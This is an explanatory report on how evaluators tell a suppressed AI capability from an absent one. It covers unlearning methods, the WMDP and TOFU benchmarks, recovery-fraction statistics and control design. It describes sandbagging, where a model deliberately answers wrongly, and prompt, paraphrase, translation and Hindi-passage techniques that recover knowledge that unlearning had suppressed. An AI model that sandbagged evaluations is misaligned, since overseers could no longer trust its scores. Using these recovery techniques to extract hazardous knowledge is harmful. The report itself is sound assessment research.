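# How to tell a suppressed AI capability from one that is absent

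## What suppressed and absent mean, and why a failed test cannot separate them

Developers, independent assessors and government institutes use capability evaluations to find out what AI language models can do. They give a model questions or tasks and score its answers. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because developers now train many models not to give certain answers, and a model that contains an answer but doesn't produce it can give the same wrong output as a model that never had the answer.

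A suppressed capability is one that the model still has but does not show under ordinary testing. An absent capability is one that the model would take about as long to learn as a comparable model that was never taught it.

We already distinguish between capability and behaviour in people. Suppose someone asks a dinner guest to say a few words in Portuguese, and she stays silent. She may never have studied it, she may have spoken it until she was ten and no longer be able to find the words, or she may speak it fluently and dislike performing. Her silence is the same in each case, so asking again in the same way won't help much in finding out which is true.

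*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes suppression in a language model. Researchers gave the model a standing instruction to answer wrongly whenever the correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it did. Under a control instruction, it readily gave the right answers. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned, were identical in both conditions, so only its behaviour had changed. Researchers call this sandbagging, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines as strategic, context-dependent suppression, distinct from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. The distinction matters for explaining a low score, but the score falls in all of these cases.

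### How training lowers a score

Refusal tuning is the simplest treatment. The developer collects questions that the model should not answer, pairs each with a reply that declines, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of examples. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant that pairs each question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer" while training continues as normal on the material to keep. This procedure makes another reply more probable, but nothing in it removes the original answer from the weights.

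Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. It requires a forget set, the material to remove, and a retain set, the material to keep. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 180 papers. Three unlearning methods come up often in work on testing.

Gradient difference starts from ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the text it ought to produce. The method raises the loss on the forget set $S_F$ and lowers it on the retain set $S_R$, by minimising

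$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F) + L(S_R).$$

The first term has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing the probability of the answers long after they have become improbable. When researchers use that term alone, the model soon produces gibberish on every subject.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, put a floor under it. Their method, NPO, compares the probability $\pi_\theta$ that the treated model gives to a forget-set answer with the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the original model gave it, and minimises the average over the forget set of

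$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. As the ratio approaches zero the loss does too, and the push fades for answers that are already improbable.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model so that its activations on hazardous text at one chosen layer move towards a large, fixed vector in a random direction. A second loss term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. The later layers then receive activations they can hardly process when the text is hazardous. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, so the other layers keep their original weights. According to *Forget What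 Comes Next* (2026), RMU is one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

The remaining treatment is alignment fine-tuning, broadly the training that makes a model helpful and keeps it from harmful output, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. It can lower a score unintentionally, for instance when a model trained to be careful about disease declines a textbook question in virology. Some alignment methods also scramble internal representations. Circuit-breaking, for example, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down once harmful content appears. From outside, the resulting model can look much like one treated with RMU.

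Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that one system may combine these treatments, with both a refusal policy and training that suppresses particular answers. They also argue that researchers overuse the word "unlearning". They class NPO as suppression of output probabilities and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and count neither as unlearning in the strict sense. So an assessor who learns that a developer has "unlearned" a subject still does not know what happened to the knowledge.

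### WMDP and TOFU

Most of the evidence on this question comes from two public test beds. One is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, on which random guessing would average 25%. The version of *The WMDP Benchmark* in the conference proceedings has 3,668 questions, and another version has 4,157. The questions cover the precursors and components of hazardous knowledge, and closely related knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. The question writers removed whatever experts flagged as sensitive.

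RMU lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The larger Yi-34B fell from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Elsewhere in the same paper they concede that an unlearned model may still retain hazardous knowledge and refuse to answer, which is the safer reading. Their scoring takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. A refusal therefore counts as a letter, usually a wrong one, so a low score could come from either refusal or ignorance.

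WMDP also has no clean comparison, because it does not specify which training texts taught the model its biology. TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, avoids this problem by using invented facts. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answers, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after, so its knowledge of the authors came from the fine-tuning.

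Researchers can also fine-tune a second copy on the retained authors alone as a never-taught reference, meaning a comparable model trained without the forget set. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats that copy as an approximation of the ideal outcome of unlearning. The method is somewhat artificial, because a model may not store facts from a few passes of fine-tuning the same way it stores knowledge from years of published biology.

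### When is a capability gone?

Researchers define an absent capability in different ways. Under what might be called the prompting definition, a capability is absent if nothing a user types can recover it while the weights stay fixed. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses this definition. It counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and as erased by the treatment if none does. By this test, Dingeto classifies RMU and NPO as erasure and circuit-breaking as concealment, and his readings of the models' activations mostly support this classification.

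The prompting definition suits a model that the public can reach only through a chat window. But nobody can try every prompt, so in practice "no prompt recovers it" means that none of the prompts tried did. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would break a treated Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the untreated model in under 50 steps, but on the treated one it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. This large difference comes from only two questions, one in biology and one in cybersecurity.

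A different definition compares the treated model with one that never saw the material. Yoon and colleagues state it formally. Let $\Theta'$ be the treated model and $\Theta_R$ a model trained only on the retain set. Both are random quantities, since training involves chance. Unlearning has succeeded approximately if

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the distribution of possible models, Dist is some measure of distance, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. The distance may concern the weights or only the outputs.

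TOFU applies the idea to outputs. For each forgotten question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to five false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one. They do this for both the treated model and the never-taught reference, then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from one distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, none of the four methods they tried, including gradient difference, produced a p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

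A pass would also need careful interpretation, because one per cent of the authors gives only forty questions, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference. Qiu and colleagues note that the comparison is rarely possible for large commercial models, because retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot get the training data.

Studies of relearning use a stricter definition of "absent", which this report uses from here on. A capability is absent if relearning it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. To test this, researchers fine-tune the treated model and a never-taught reference model on the same material and compare how fast each improves. Similarly, two weeks in Lisbon would help the dinner guest who spoke Portuguese as a child far more than the one who never studied it, even if neither could say a word on arrival.

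A single model can pass one of these tests and fail another. On Dingeto's account, a model treated with RMU has lost its hazardous knowledge by the prompting definition. Dingeto also accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a reason: standard RMU pushes hardest along the dominant directions of the model's representations, where later training easily reverses the change. By the relearning definition, the knowledge may be largely still there. The treated model also does not match one that was never taught the material. A never-taught model would make a fluent wrong guess, whereas the treated models in Li and colleagues' prompt search wrote gibberish.

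The verdicts can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a fact an unlearned model no longer recalls directly can often still be recovered by reasoning from related facts. A model that never saw the fact might deduce it from the same related facts. If so, the unlearned model would match its never-taught reference, even though a well-chosen prompt still elicits the answer.

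Much of this depends on who is testing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks claims of forgetting from weakest to strongest. The weakest claim is that the forgetting holds against people who can only send the model ordinary questions. The strongest is that it holds even against people who have the weights, a standard the survey describes as an open challenge.

### Successes count for more than failures

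Elicitation is any effort by a tester to get the best performance a model can give, and a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a treated model produces the right answer, the capability is present, provided that the test did not supply the answer. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model that had undergone unlearning on TOFU mostly failed to name an invented author when asked who was born in a given city on a given date. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer, stopping just before the name, the model filled in the right name with high accuracy. The opening only repeated details from the question, so the name must have come from the weights. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the phrasing of the answer.

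The proviso matters because a right answer would have shown much less if the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on other questions containing the same name. The model could have learned the name from those questions.

A failure is informative only to the extent that the check would have found the capability if it were there. The relevant quantity is the check's sensitivity, how often it detects a capability that is known to be present. Suppose an assessor gives probability $p$ to the capability being present, and uses a check with sensitivity $s$ that never succeeds falsely. After a failed check the probability of presence becomes

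$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

If a capability is equally likely to be hidden or absent before testing, a failed check that catches nine in ten hidden capabilities lowers the probability that it is hidden to about 9%. A check that catches only three in ten lowers it to 41%, which is weak evidence that the capability is absent. If nobody has measured $s$, the share of hidden capabilities the check catches, the failed check does not support any particular probability.

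Even odds are also too low a starting point when an evaluation has already flagged the capability and a later version of the model scores low. The flag is good evidence that the capability was once in the weights, and the known treatments often leave it there. An assessor might reasonably start at 90%. If the model then fails the strong check, there is still a 47% chance that the capability is present. If it fails the weak one, the chance is 86%.

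The developer, meanwhile, may want to relax other safeguards because of the new score. The case for doing so comes from Li and colleagues, who argue that an unlearned model is safer even after a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats its refusals) because it has nothing hazardous left to reveal. That argument works only if the knowledge is really out of reach, and what counts as out of reach depends on how the model is released. For a model behind a chat window, resistance to prompts may be enough. If customers can fine-tune the model, or anyone can download its weights, what matters is how much effort it takes to restore the capability.

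## Reference models and controls

Whichever check an assessor runs, the resulting score means little on its own. Suppose a treated model answers 34% of a set of four-choice questions correctly before the check and 60% after it. The check may have uncovered knowledge that the treatment had hidden. It may also have taught the model some of the answers, or made it better at multiple-choice questions in general. Or the questions may be so easy to guess that a model with no relevant training would also score 60%.

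Three comparisons help to separate these explanations. The original model, before treatment, shows how much there was to recover. The never-taught reference shows what a comparable model scores from guessing and general knowledge alone. Control questions about facts that none of the models were taught show how the check affects scores when there is nothing to uncover.

### The recovery fraction

The scores of the original model and the never-taught reference mark the two ends of a scale, and the recovery fraction places the treated model on it:

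$$\text{recovery fraction}=\frac{\text{score after the check}-\text{reference score}}{\text{original score}-\text{reference score}}.$$

The recovery fraction is 0 if the treated model does no better than the reference and 1 if it does as well as the original. If the original model scores 90% on questions about invented authors and the reference scores 30%, a treated model that scores 60% after the check has a recovery fraction of (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 0.5.

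The reference model should go through the same check before anyone uses its score. If the check raises that score from 30% to 42%, hidden knowledge isn't needed to explain 12 points of the treated model's rise, and the fraction falls to (60 − 42)/(90 − 42), or 0.375. The original model should go through the check too, since a prompt that helps a treated model may also help an untreated one.

Published results often lack a reference model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, searched automatically for a text string to put before the WMDP biology questions. On Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, the string raised the score from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Using random guessing (25%) as the reference score gives a recovery fraction of 0.73. But a model trained on plenty of ordinary biology and none of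 the hazardous material would probably beat random guessing. If it scored 40%, the fraction would be 0.57, and if it scored 50%, 0.27. A reference score that is too low makes the fraction too high, so 0.73 is best treated as an upper limit.

The fraction also becomes unstable when the original and the reference score almost the same. With scores of 40% and 35% on a hundred questions, two extra right answers move it by 0.4. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology because the cybersecurity scores had a much smaller gap and varied more.

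Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, compare the original model's loss on the deleted records with that of a reference model retrained without them, and measure the fraction of this gap that a treatment closes. This is one minus the recovery fraction, computed on loss. If the gap is below 0.001, they do not count the treatment as a success, whatever the fraction. They also require the treatment to close at least half of the gap while shifting the loss on the kept records by no more than a fifth of the gap. Without the limit on kept records, a treatment that damaged the whole model could pass, since damage raises the loss on the deleted records too.

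### Why matching the reference on familiar wording is not enough

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, tested these comparisons in a setting where they knew what every model had learned. They took nine small open models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which fix the randomness in training. This gave 45 combinations of model and seed, which they call cells. In each cell, they produced the original model by teaching the model eight facts about made-up names, four to forget and four to retain, in several phrasings mixed with ordinary text. They trained the never-taught reference in the same way but left out the four forget facts.

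The retain facts keep the exercise honest. Without them, an unlearning method could succeed by simply restoring the weights from before the facts arrived.

Yang and Yeung then produced 820 treated models, using several methods at various strengths. Some methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, lower the probability of the answers. One trains the model to respond to the forget facts as it did before it learned them, and others change the weights more directly. Researchers usually judge such a model by comparing its output probabilities with those of the reference on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung also compared them on paraphrases that had not been used in any training.

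The differences are in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. An answer to which the model gives probability $p$ has a loss of $-\ln p$, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 nats and a probability of 0.05 gives about 3. Among the treated models that the usual comparison rated adequate, the loss on paraphrases of the facts to be forgotten was on average 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. These models matched the reference on the training sentences but still retained the facts, as their lower loss on the paraphrases shows.

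Paraphrases exposed leftover knowledge in 77% to 87% of the models from methods that train on particular sentences, including gradient ascent and NPO. With methods that change the weights directly, the forgetting held for new wording, but the models' knowledge of facts they were meant to keep was damaged. An assessor with a perfect reference can therefore still reach the wrong verdict by asking only the questions the developer trained on.

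### Putting the reference through the test

Yang and Yeung originally set three conditions for a pass. The treated model had to show no leftover knowledge on the paraphrases. Its loss on the retain facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. After it briefly relearned the forget facts, its outputs on other material had to return to within 0.5 nats of the original model's. Only 3 of the 820 treated models met all three conditions, which looks like a very poor result for unlearning.

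They then ran the reference through the same tests, and it met all three conditions in only 1 of 45 cells. It met the paraphrase condition in 43 cells, the retain condition in 11 and the relearning condition in 7. Even the original model, which had learned the retain facts, met the retain condition in only 4 cells, because small models trained this lightly seldom reach the required loss. Its median loss was 1.20 nats. The thresholds were wrong, so the failure of the 817 other models is weak evidence about the methods that produced them.

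Badly chosen controls can also make a model appear to remember records it never saw in fine-tuning. Gulati and Wunder used a membership test, which tries to infer from a model's loss whether a record was in its fine-tuning data. The test's AUC is 0.5 when it cannot separate the deleted records from the controls, and near 0 or 1 when it separates them well. Auditors commonly take 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. On a set of book excerpts, a Qwen model retrained without the deleted records scored 0.257, so by that standard it had failed to forget them.

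The problem came from the controls, which were drawn from a different population of books than the deleted records. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused excerpts from the same pool as the deleted records, the AUC moved to 0.523. The mismatch had not shown up before fine-tuning, when the model's AUC was an unremarkable 0.46. They replaced the controls after seeing the problem, and only for one pairing of model and dataset, so the mismatch explains that case but may not explain others.

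They also found that a badly damaged model can score close to 0.5. On a different dataset, four of seven strengths of one unlearning method had average scores close to 0.5, but all four had raised the model's perplexity on the retained records, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at least twelvefold.

### How many controls a test needs

A test can also fail because it has too few control questions to support a conclusion. Yang and Yeung's paraphrase test shows why. For each forget fact, they take the treated model's loss and subtract the loss of the base model, which had learned none of the facts. They do the same for control facts, which they invented in the same way but taught to no model. General damage to the treated model raises its loss on both sets. They then rank all the differences. If the forget facts cluster at the low end, the treated model still knows them.

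When $m$ forget facts are ranked together with $n$ controls, there are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ arrangements of the two groups, all equally likely if the model has truly forgotten the facts. The strongest possible evidence of leftover knowledge is for every forget fact to rank below every control. Only one arrangement does this, so the smallest p-value the test can produce is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. With four forget facts and four controls, that is 1/70, or about 0.014.

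That would do for a single model at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the forget facts and the controls would have to separate almost perfectly. In most cells, however, Yang and Yeung were testing 20 treated models, and the more models one tests, the more likely a false alarm becomes. They use Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. In general, for $K$ models and a threshold $\alpha$, the test can reject a model only if

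$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 400, but four controls give only 70 arrangements, so the test could not reject any of the 820 models, however much they remembered. With 16 controls, there are 4,845 arrangements and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002. The test then rejected 498 models. Eight controls would have been just enough, with 495 arrangements.

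The model only has to score extra control questions, so adding them takes little work. Forget facts are harder to add, because teaching the model more facts changes the model under study. A developer whose evaluation has only a handful of control questions may have no good reason to use so few.

Meeting the condition makes a rejection possible, but the test can still miss faint traces of knowledge. Of the 322 models that the test did not reject with 16 controls, Yang and Yeung judged only 28% close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent to it.

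Yang and Yeung also measured the test's sensitivity on models with known contents, using held-out paraphrases. The test rejected the original model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44. They then subtracted a fixed amount from the original model's raw scores for the forgotten answers before the model turned them into probabilities. This suppresses the answers but leaves the knowledge intact. The paraphrase test accepted the suppressed model in 28 of 45 cells, so a test that reliably rejects an untreated model can still miss a suppressed one. The paraphrase test checks only for too little forgetting, so it cannot detect too much. Adding their other question-based comparisons with the reference reduced the number of accepted cells to 12. Yang and Yeung say that catching the remaining cases would require relearning or access to the weights.

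### Noise between retrainings

Yang and Yeung measured how much never-taught reference models vary by rebuilding theirs three times in one cell for each model family and comparing the loss on each fact between versions. They took the 90th percentile of these differences as the noise level. It was 0.93 nats for the median family, a factor of about 2.5 in probability, and ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the five families. If a treated model differs from its reference by less than this, the difference could be due to retraining alone.

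A gap of 2.82 nats on a single fact would be unremarkable in Qwen, the noisiest family, but the 2.82 nats here is an average across hundreds of facts, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The noise level is itself uncertain because, as Yang and Yeung acknowledge, three retrainings are few for estimating a 90th percentile.

Noise can also make a test too lenient. When Yang and Yeung reset their thresholds around the reference and allowed each model family its own noise level, 38 of the 820 treated models passed, 29 of them Qwen models. Under the strictest family's noise level, 4 passed.

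The original model also varies from run to run. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five different seeds before unlearning 1% of the authors. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the whole range of possible outcomes, so comparing two methods on one training run each could easily rank them wrongly. *RULER* (2026), which compares the internal representations of a treated model and a reference, reduces this noise by starting the original and the reference from the same seed. It also compares independently retrained references with each other to confirm that a difference of zero is achievable.

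Routine updates, as well as chance, can change a model. When Gulati and Wunder repeated the original fine-tuning with fresh randomness, the loss on the deleted records barely changed on average. A routine update on 200 new records, with no deletion, moved that loss 13% of the way to the reference on one dataset and 6% on another. If a developer has updated a model between the treatment and the test, some of the apparent forgetting may come from the update.

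### Tests that teach

Information added by the test is knowledge the model gains from the test's own prompts, examples or fine-tuning data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this information can enter the model by routes that look safe.

Assessors often fine-tune a treated model on the retain set, assuming that it can't learn the forgotten answers from material about other subjects. Feng and colleagues tested this on TOFU, which they turned into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, so its training data could not have included any of the authors. After fine-tuning on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it scored significantly better on the rest. The authors are fictional and unrelated, so the gain must come from regularities in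 the dataset.

Feng and colleagues do not say which regularities. GPT-4 generated all of TOFU's fictional authors, and patterns in its writing may make the right option easier to spot. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests sentence form as another possible cause. In one case in that study, fine-tuning on sentences built like the forgotten ones restored the forgotten names after a few updates, while fine-tuning on sentences about the same topic restored nothing. But those models had learned the names before unlearning, so the result concerns recovery more than teaching. Whatever the cause, applying the same fine-tuning to a reference model that was never taught the material would show the size of the effect.

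Feng and colleagues' other example is the optimised prompt of Łucki and colleagues. The prompt was 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and the model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the prompt could carry up to $100\times\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 1,500 bits. The answer to a four-choice question takes two bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the answers to 55% of some 1,300 questions would take about 1,430 bits, so the prompt had room for them.

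If anything, the calculation overstates how much a prompt would need to store. Guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 53.9% on 1,273 questions would need only about 490 stored answers, or some 980 bits. But a prompt can contain only what its maker put there. Łucki and colleagues optimised theirs on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Their search also steered the treated model's activations towards those of the original, which gave it more information but not the other 1,267 answers, so it is hard to see how those could have got into the prompt.

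Some evidence also suggests that optimised prompts use little of their capacity. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, searched for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given text exactly. For famous quotations, a few tokens were often enough. For text posted online after the model's training period, they found no prompt much shorter than the text. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and carries far less than the 15 bits a prompt token can hold, so a prompt that used its full capacity could have been much shorter.

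Feng and colleagues conclude from an experiment that an optimised prompt can put knowledge into a model. They overtrained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test questions, then optimised a prompt on that copy using seven of the questions. Putting this prompt before the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have added knowledge, since the overtrained copy had seen all the answers, but it may instead have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew about biology. Testing a prompt optimised on a copy that had never seen the answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

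A prompt raised the score by 14 points in a model that had not undergone unlearning. Under either explanation, a similar rise in a model that has undergone it is not, by itself, evidence of suppressed knowledge.

A recovery fraction also needs an original score and a reference score in the same answer format as the check. Łucki and colleagues reported 53.9% when scoring by answer letter. When Feng and colleagues had the model write out its answers, the same kind of prompt gave 26.3%. That is about what guessing gives if the question still lists the four options, but far more than guessing gives if the model has to come up with the answer unaided.

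Feng and colleagues conclude from this that a check should add as little information as possible and reflect how people will use the model. They recommend that assessors declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a check may add, and report what a model reveals in each of several answer formats. They also recommend using memorisation tests as a high bar. If a short prompt can make a treated model reproduce a training text, the unlearning has failed, but the absence of such a prompt is inconclusive.

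The injection budget is a good idea, but bits are a poor way to measure it, because they count how much information a prompt could carry rather than how much it helps the model. A better measure is how much the same check raises the score of a reference model that was never taught the capability.

### When there is no never-taught reference

A retrained reference is rarely an option for large commercial models, so Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating what it does and does not approximate.

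If the developer taught the material during fine-tuning, the assessor can repeat only that stage without it. This gives something close to a true reference and takes fairly little compute. If the knowledge came from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model reads most of its text, the assessor can train a smaller model with and without the material, which at least shows how easily the questions can be guessed. The assessor can also use a copy of the model saved before the material arrived. Either substitute will probably score too low, because a smaller model is worse at working things out and an earlier copy also lacks everything else the model learned later. A low reference score inflates the recovery fraction, so these substitutes make the assessor more likely to conclude that a capability is suppressed, which is safer for the public but unfair to the developer.

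Training a model from scratch is expensive, but a few research groups have done so on data with the hazardous biology filtered out, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Others train models with hidden facts, so they know beforehand what a check should find. Both kinds of model help in judging how well the checks work, though neither is a reference for a particular commercial system.

Control facts that no model has seen require no training. An assessor can invent them, or write questions about findings published after the model's training data ends. They can stand in for the reference model only if the forgotten facts are as hard to guess as the controls, and in TOFU they are not. When Yang and Yeung applied their test to Phi-1.5, the reference model, which was never taught the forgotten authors, had a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2 nats on them, because a model trained on the other authors picks up the style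 and can partly guess the answers. Brand-new questions had a loss of about 8 nats. With 40 forget questions and 40 controls, the test rejected every treated model in all three runs, but it held them to a standard that the reference model itself did not meet.

Yang and Yeung suggest a way to spot this problem in advance. They give the base model, which never learned the facts, a prompt containing the evidence for each fact, then subtract the original model's loss from the base model's loss. This estimates the gap between reference and original, which is the denominator of the recovery fraction on the loss scale. In a controlled experiment that varied how far the retained facts implied the forgotten ones, the estimate ranked the cases almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97) but was off by 1.7 nats on average. An assessor can use it to detect a gap close to zero, but it is too rough to replace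 a reference.

A never-taught model may also answer some forget-set questions correctly because the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. Yoon and colleagues consider this proper behaviour for a reference model, since a model that relies on permitted data has nothing to unlearn. In hazardous biology, however, a dangerous answer is just as dangerous if the model learned it from permitted data. The recovery fraction measures only how much of the treatment has been undone, so a safety decision also needs the raw score after the check.

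## Rewording, translating and reformatting the questions

The easiest way to look for a suppressed capability is to ask for it differently. If a treatment has removed a fact, the model should fail however the tester asks. If it has only trained the model to avoid the answer after certain wordings, a paraphrase, a question that approaches the fact from another angle, or the same question in Spanish may bring the answer back. Using held-out paraphrases, Yang and Yeung found leftover knowledge in most of the models they treated with gradient ascent or NPO.

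### Building the variants

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how many ways a tester can ask about a single fact. It covers four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, with 25 facts about each. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question leaves out the name, asking how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model must first work out which event is meant. Each type of question about a fact has 15 variants, ten paraphrases and five with a blank to fill in, which makes 1,125 test questions per topic. One language model wrote the variants used in treatment and a different one wrote the test variants, so that a treated model could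 not pass by recognising a writing style.

Every variant has to keep the meaning of the original. *SAUL* (2026) instructs the model that writes its paraphrases to keep the answer and the type of question the same, change the sentence structure, and copy no more than three words in a row. Translation needs more care. Translating "which city" as "where", for example, makes a country an acceptable answer. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each question back into English without seeing the original, then compared the result with the original. A second model reviewed every translation, and people checked 20 random batches of 100.

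The tester then runs all the variants on the original model, the treated model and, if there is one, the never-taught reference. Some variants are hard for any model. If the original model can't answer a question rewritten as a poem, the treated model's failure on the poem can't be attributed to the treatment.

Testers should report both the average recovery across variants and the result for the variant that recovers the most. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses the worst case for forget questions and the average for retained ones. This makes sense because a user who keeps trying needs only one phrasing that works, while a single bad paraphrase that makes the model fail on retained material shows little. Peleg and colleagues likewise count a fact as forgotten only if none of its variants recovers it.

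However, worst-case scoring counts lucky guesses as knowledge. On four-choice questions, a model that guessed independently on each of 15 variants would get at least one right for $1-0.75^{15}$, or about 99%, of the facts. Real guesses are less independent, but the score would still be far too high. To account for guessing, the tester can score the never-taught reference the same way or ask for written answers, as Peleg and colleagues did.

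### What rewording recovers

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions, using models from three families. They rewrote each question as a conversation and as a poem, removed its technical terms or replaced them with variables, and translated it into about ten languages. In other variants, they put unrelated text in English, Latin or Hindi before the unchanged question.

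Most of these changes barely affected the scores. Zephyr-7B treated with RMU scored about 30% on the original questions and between 27% and 33% on the variants. Zephyr treated with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), another unlearning method, also scored about 30% on the original questions, but it scored 57% with the Hindi passage in front, not far below the untreated model's 66.5%. English and Latin passages raised its score to about 40%, and translating the question itself into Hindi left it at 29%.

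The Hindi passage was placeholder text. It contained no biology, and models treated with other methods gained nothing comparable from it, so the extra answers almost certainly came from the ELM model's own weights. Three other models treated with ELM gained between 18 and 25 points. Jang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression. This is a problem for assessors, because few people would have thought of trying such a passage.

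Jang and colleagues' conclusion that RMU removes knowledge robustly is hard to accept in general, given the results of Peleg and colleagues. Peleg's group treated Llama-3.2-3B to forget the Challenger disaster, using only direct questions, and then tested it on all three kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts that at least one variant recovered. The last column gives the results for models whose treatment also included reverse questions and a wider range of material to keep.

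| Treatment | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Any question, after broader treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The RMU model revealed one of 25 facts when asked directly, and 20 when indirect questions were added. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* points to a likely reason. The RMU model malfunctioned on every capitalised "Challenger", even in questions unrelated to the accident, but not on the word in lower case. The suppression seems to depend on the name, which indirect and reverse questions leave out. Most of Jang and colleagues' variants kept the question's technical vocabulary, which may be why RMU withstood them.

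The reverse questions are weaker evidence. Only two space shuttles were lost in flight, so a model that had forgotten the details could often guess the Challenger. The facts came from pretraining, so there is no comparison model that was never taught them, and we can't measure how often such a model would guess correctly. A model is much less likely to guess "73 seconds", so the 80% on direct and indirect questions is better evidence.

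Gradient difference looks best in the table, but applying it to direct questions also cut the model's score on retained questions from 51% to 24%, so some of the apparent forgetting is general damage.

The pattern holds for other material too. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used to unlearn scientific claims, but far fewer on reworded questions about the same claims. *OFMU* (2025) reports that NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, were less effective on TOFU questions that needed two or three steps of reasoning, and on questions in a second language.

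### Asking in another language

Cross-lingual tests apply a treatment such as unlearning in one language and question the model in others. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about the invented authors in one language, trained it in one language to say that it did not know about two of them, and then questioned it in all five languages, including English. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by whether they matched the correct answer in meaning.

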